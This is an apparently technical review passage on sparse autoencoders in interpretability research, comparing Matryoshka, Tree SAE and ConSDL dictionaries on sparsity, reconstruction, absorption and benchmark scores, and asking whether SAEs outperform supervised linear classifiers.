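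The frontier claim covers an unusual range. The paper defines "L0" as the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser representation. The table gives results on ImageNet photographs for dictionaries with eight times as many latents as CLIP's embedding has dimensions. The third column is converted from the reported shares.

| SAE | Share of latents at zero | Active latents per embedding dimension | Variance unexplained |
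|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 0.4 | 17.2% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 64.9% | 2.8 | 0.4% |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 55.3% | 3.6 | 0.2% |

The Matryoshka SAE with equal weights is sparser than both ReLU SAEs and reconstructs at least as well. The TopK SAEs are sparser than the Matryoshka SAEs but reconstruct less accurately, so neither type is better on both measures. Both Matryoshka SAEs use more active latents than the embedding has dimensions. As many independent directions as there are dimensions can reproduce any vector exactly, so low error at this density is weak evidence that the directions are features. For comparison, an SAE with an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B has about 0.02 active latents per dimension.

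The TopK rows are also odd. They show 95% of the dictionary at zero, but a limit of 64 active latents should leave about 99% at zero. Perhaps the researchers lifted the limit when testing, as they did for their own design.

In a smaller experiment that allows a closer comparison, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAE with only two limits, 128 and 256. It was about as sparse as the TopK SAE with k = 128 and reconstructed about as well as the one with k = 256. This improves on the frontier, but we would half expect it, since every term in the loss rewards reconstruction with few active latents from the whole dictionary. It doesn't show that a nested dictionary can avoid worse reconstruction.

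### Tree SAE keeps the nested loss and reconstructs better

*Tree SAE* poses a more direct challenge. It divides latents into two or four levels and gives most of them a parent. A latent with a parent can fire only when that parent fires, which rules out absorption between the two. In the two-feature example, if the parent latent did not fire on p + c, the child latent could not fire either, and nothing would reconstruct the input. Latents attached directly to the root of the tree have no such restriction and can still absorb.

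The experiments use layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, L0 values from 32 to 80 and 500 million tokens. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs have the same level sizes and nearly the same number of active latents per level. At an L0 of 32, for example, the two-level Tree SAE uses 26 latents from the first level and 6 from the second, to match the Matryoshka SAE's averages of 26.11 and 5.89.

| Measure | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka | Tree SAE compared with TopK |
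|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | About equal | Better |
| Overlap between latents (composition) | Slightly worse | Much better |
| Variance explained and next-token loss | Clearly better | Clearly better |

If this result holds up, a dictionary can preserve general latents and still achieve a better sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff than an ordinary SAE, at least on this model. The Matryoshka SAE's higher error would then not be an unavoidable consequence of learning good features.

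Tree SAE also uses the nested loss, so these results don't show that the loss is what makes Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse. Each level, together with the levels above it, must reconstruct the input, as each prefix must in a Matryoshka SAE. Tree SAE differs in that it lets a child latent activate only when its parent is active, fixes the number of active latents per level, and periodically moves dead latents to parents with a large remaining error. The paper tests this last procedure separately, but only for its effect on dead latents, so the source of the better reconstruction remains unknown.

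My best guess is that Tree SAE's gain in reconstruction comes from its parent rule, which turns selection into several steps because a child can be selected only on inputs where its parent is already active. Matching Pursuit SAEs also select in steps and reconstruct even better in this experiment, yet they show more absorption than TopK SAEs. So the gain may come partly from a more capable encoder and not from better directions. Unlike theirs, Tree SAE's absorption score stays as good as the Matryoshka SAE's.

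*Tree SAE* also disputes how earlier work identified hierarchies. Under the usual method, one latent counts as the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs where the other fires. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens can pass this test with many unrelated "children". Even in a Matryoshka SAE, the researchers found a latent that was active on at least 98% of the inputs for each of two others, one of them unrelated. Their stricter test trains a classifier to detect the child and requires the directions of both parent and child to be among the five most similar to the classifier's. Tree SAE finds many more pairs that pass this test.

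This score is also biased, because hedging can raise it. Suppose the classifier for the child in the two-feature example learns the direction p + c. The correct parent direction, p, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, while the hedged parent direction, p + c/7, has 0.80. Tree SAE's lead on hierarchy depends on this score, but its lead on absorption and reconstruction does not.

### Replacing the encoder

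Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the non-negative latent strengths that minimise squared error plus a sparsity penalty. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, which removes shrinkage, before updating the latents' directions. An extra term discourages latents that fire together from pointing the same way.

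ConSDL was tested on synthetic data built from 3,072 to 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at once. It recovered the directions and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The SAEs it was compared with, including Matryoshka SAEs, did much worse when there were many directions and some were far more common than others.

In one of their tests, better reconstruction went with better recovery only when the dictionary was already right. The researchers kept the directions of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the strengths the encoder assigned to them with better ones. For a ReLU SAE that had already learned nearly all of the 3,072 true directions, variance explained rose from 0.66 to 0.89, and the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE trained on 12,288 directions, most of which it had got wrong, variance explained rose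 from 0.40 to 0.42 and the correlation stayed at 0.02.

On real activations, ConSDL reconstructs about as well as the SAEs it was compared with, and its dictionaries are more consistent between training runs. When the researchers grouped the latents of CLIP dictionaries by direction, the group sizes had a rank correlation between runs of 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher who finds a concept in one Matryoshka SAE may therefore find the latents arranged differently in one from another run.

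So recovery can improve without making reconstruction worse, but Choi and colleagues don't show that ConSDL can keep the general latents that nesting protects. Their synthetic features are independent, so there are no parent features for more specific latents to absorb. On CLIP, a single "golden retriever" latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponds to six in a larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. They present this as finer-grained discovery, but someone who wanted one latent for golden retrievers could fairly call it feature splitting. The method also needs far more computation than an encoder, and they tested it only on small models.

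### Better than another SAE, or better than no SAE?

Google DeepMind used the Matryoshka method to train *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. In its announcement, DeepMind says the method helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. This is the most important practical endorsement of nesting, because many researchers use these collections instead of training their own SAEs. It isn't independent evidence, though, because Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-authored the Matryoshka paper.

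The decision also assumes that the user wants an SAE. Most SAEBench scores compare SAEs only with one another, but a few also allow comparison with a supervised method. An SCR of 1 is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. In Ghosh and colleagues' results on Gemma, nesting raises SCR from 0.26 to 0.43, so deleting 20 latents still achieves less than half of what labelled data would. On RAVEL, their Matryoshka SAEs score between 0.56 and 0.62, while the supervised method in SAEBench scores 0.87. On both metrics, the difference between the two SAE designs is small compared with the difference between either design and the supervised method.

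Whether an SAE latent fires on a single token depends on a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold, so the latent is a linear classifier whose weights were learned without labels. Given enough good labels, a linear classifier trained directly on the concept should be at least as accurate on similar data. An SAE can therefore help detect a concept only if the labels are few, wrong or unrepresentative.

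Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested those conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using scarce data, unbalanced classes, corrupted labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based classifiers did best on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. Simple baselines also did about as well as SAEs at finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data.

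In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear classifiers trained on the activations beat those that used SAE latents. As a result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, nine months before *Gemma Scope 2* appeared.

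The main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues used the first Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are not nested, so they do not measure how far nesting would narrow the gap to supervised baselines. Nesting could help where the latent for a broad concept fails to fire on some examples, because a classifier built on that latent would miss them too. On Gemma, nesting improved one-latent accuracy by 0.05 over BatchTopK, but BatchTopK is a weak competitor. Choi and colleagues found no such gain when they tested small models on the same 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled.

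For a known concept with labelled examples, a linear classifier is the sensible first choice, and the frontier and SAEBench are both irrelevant. An SAE makes more sense when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because a classifier can't be trained without labels. A general latent that covers its whole concept should be most valuable here, since a person browsing a dictionary has no way to notice that the "starts with S" latent ignores "short". But there is also the least evidence for this use, because absorption, SCR, TPP and sparse probing all begin with a concept that someone has already chosen.
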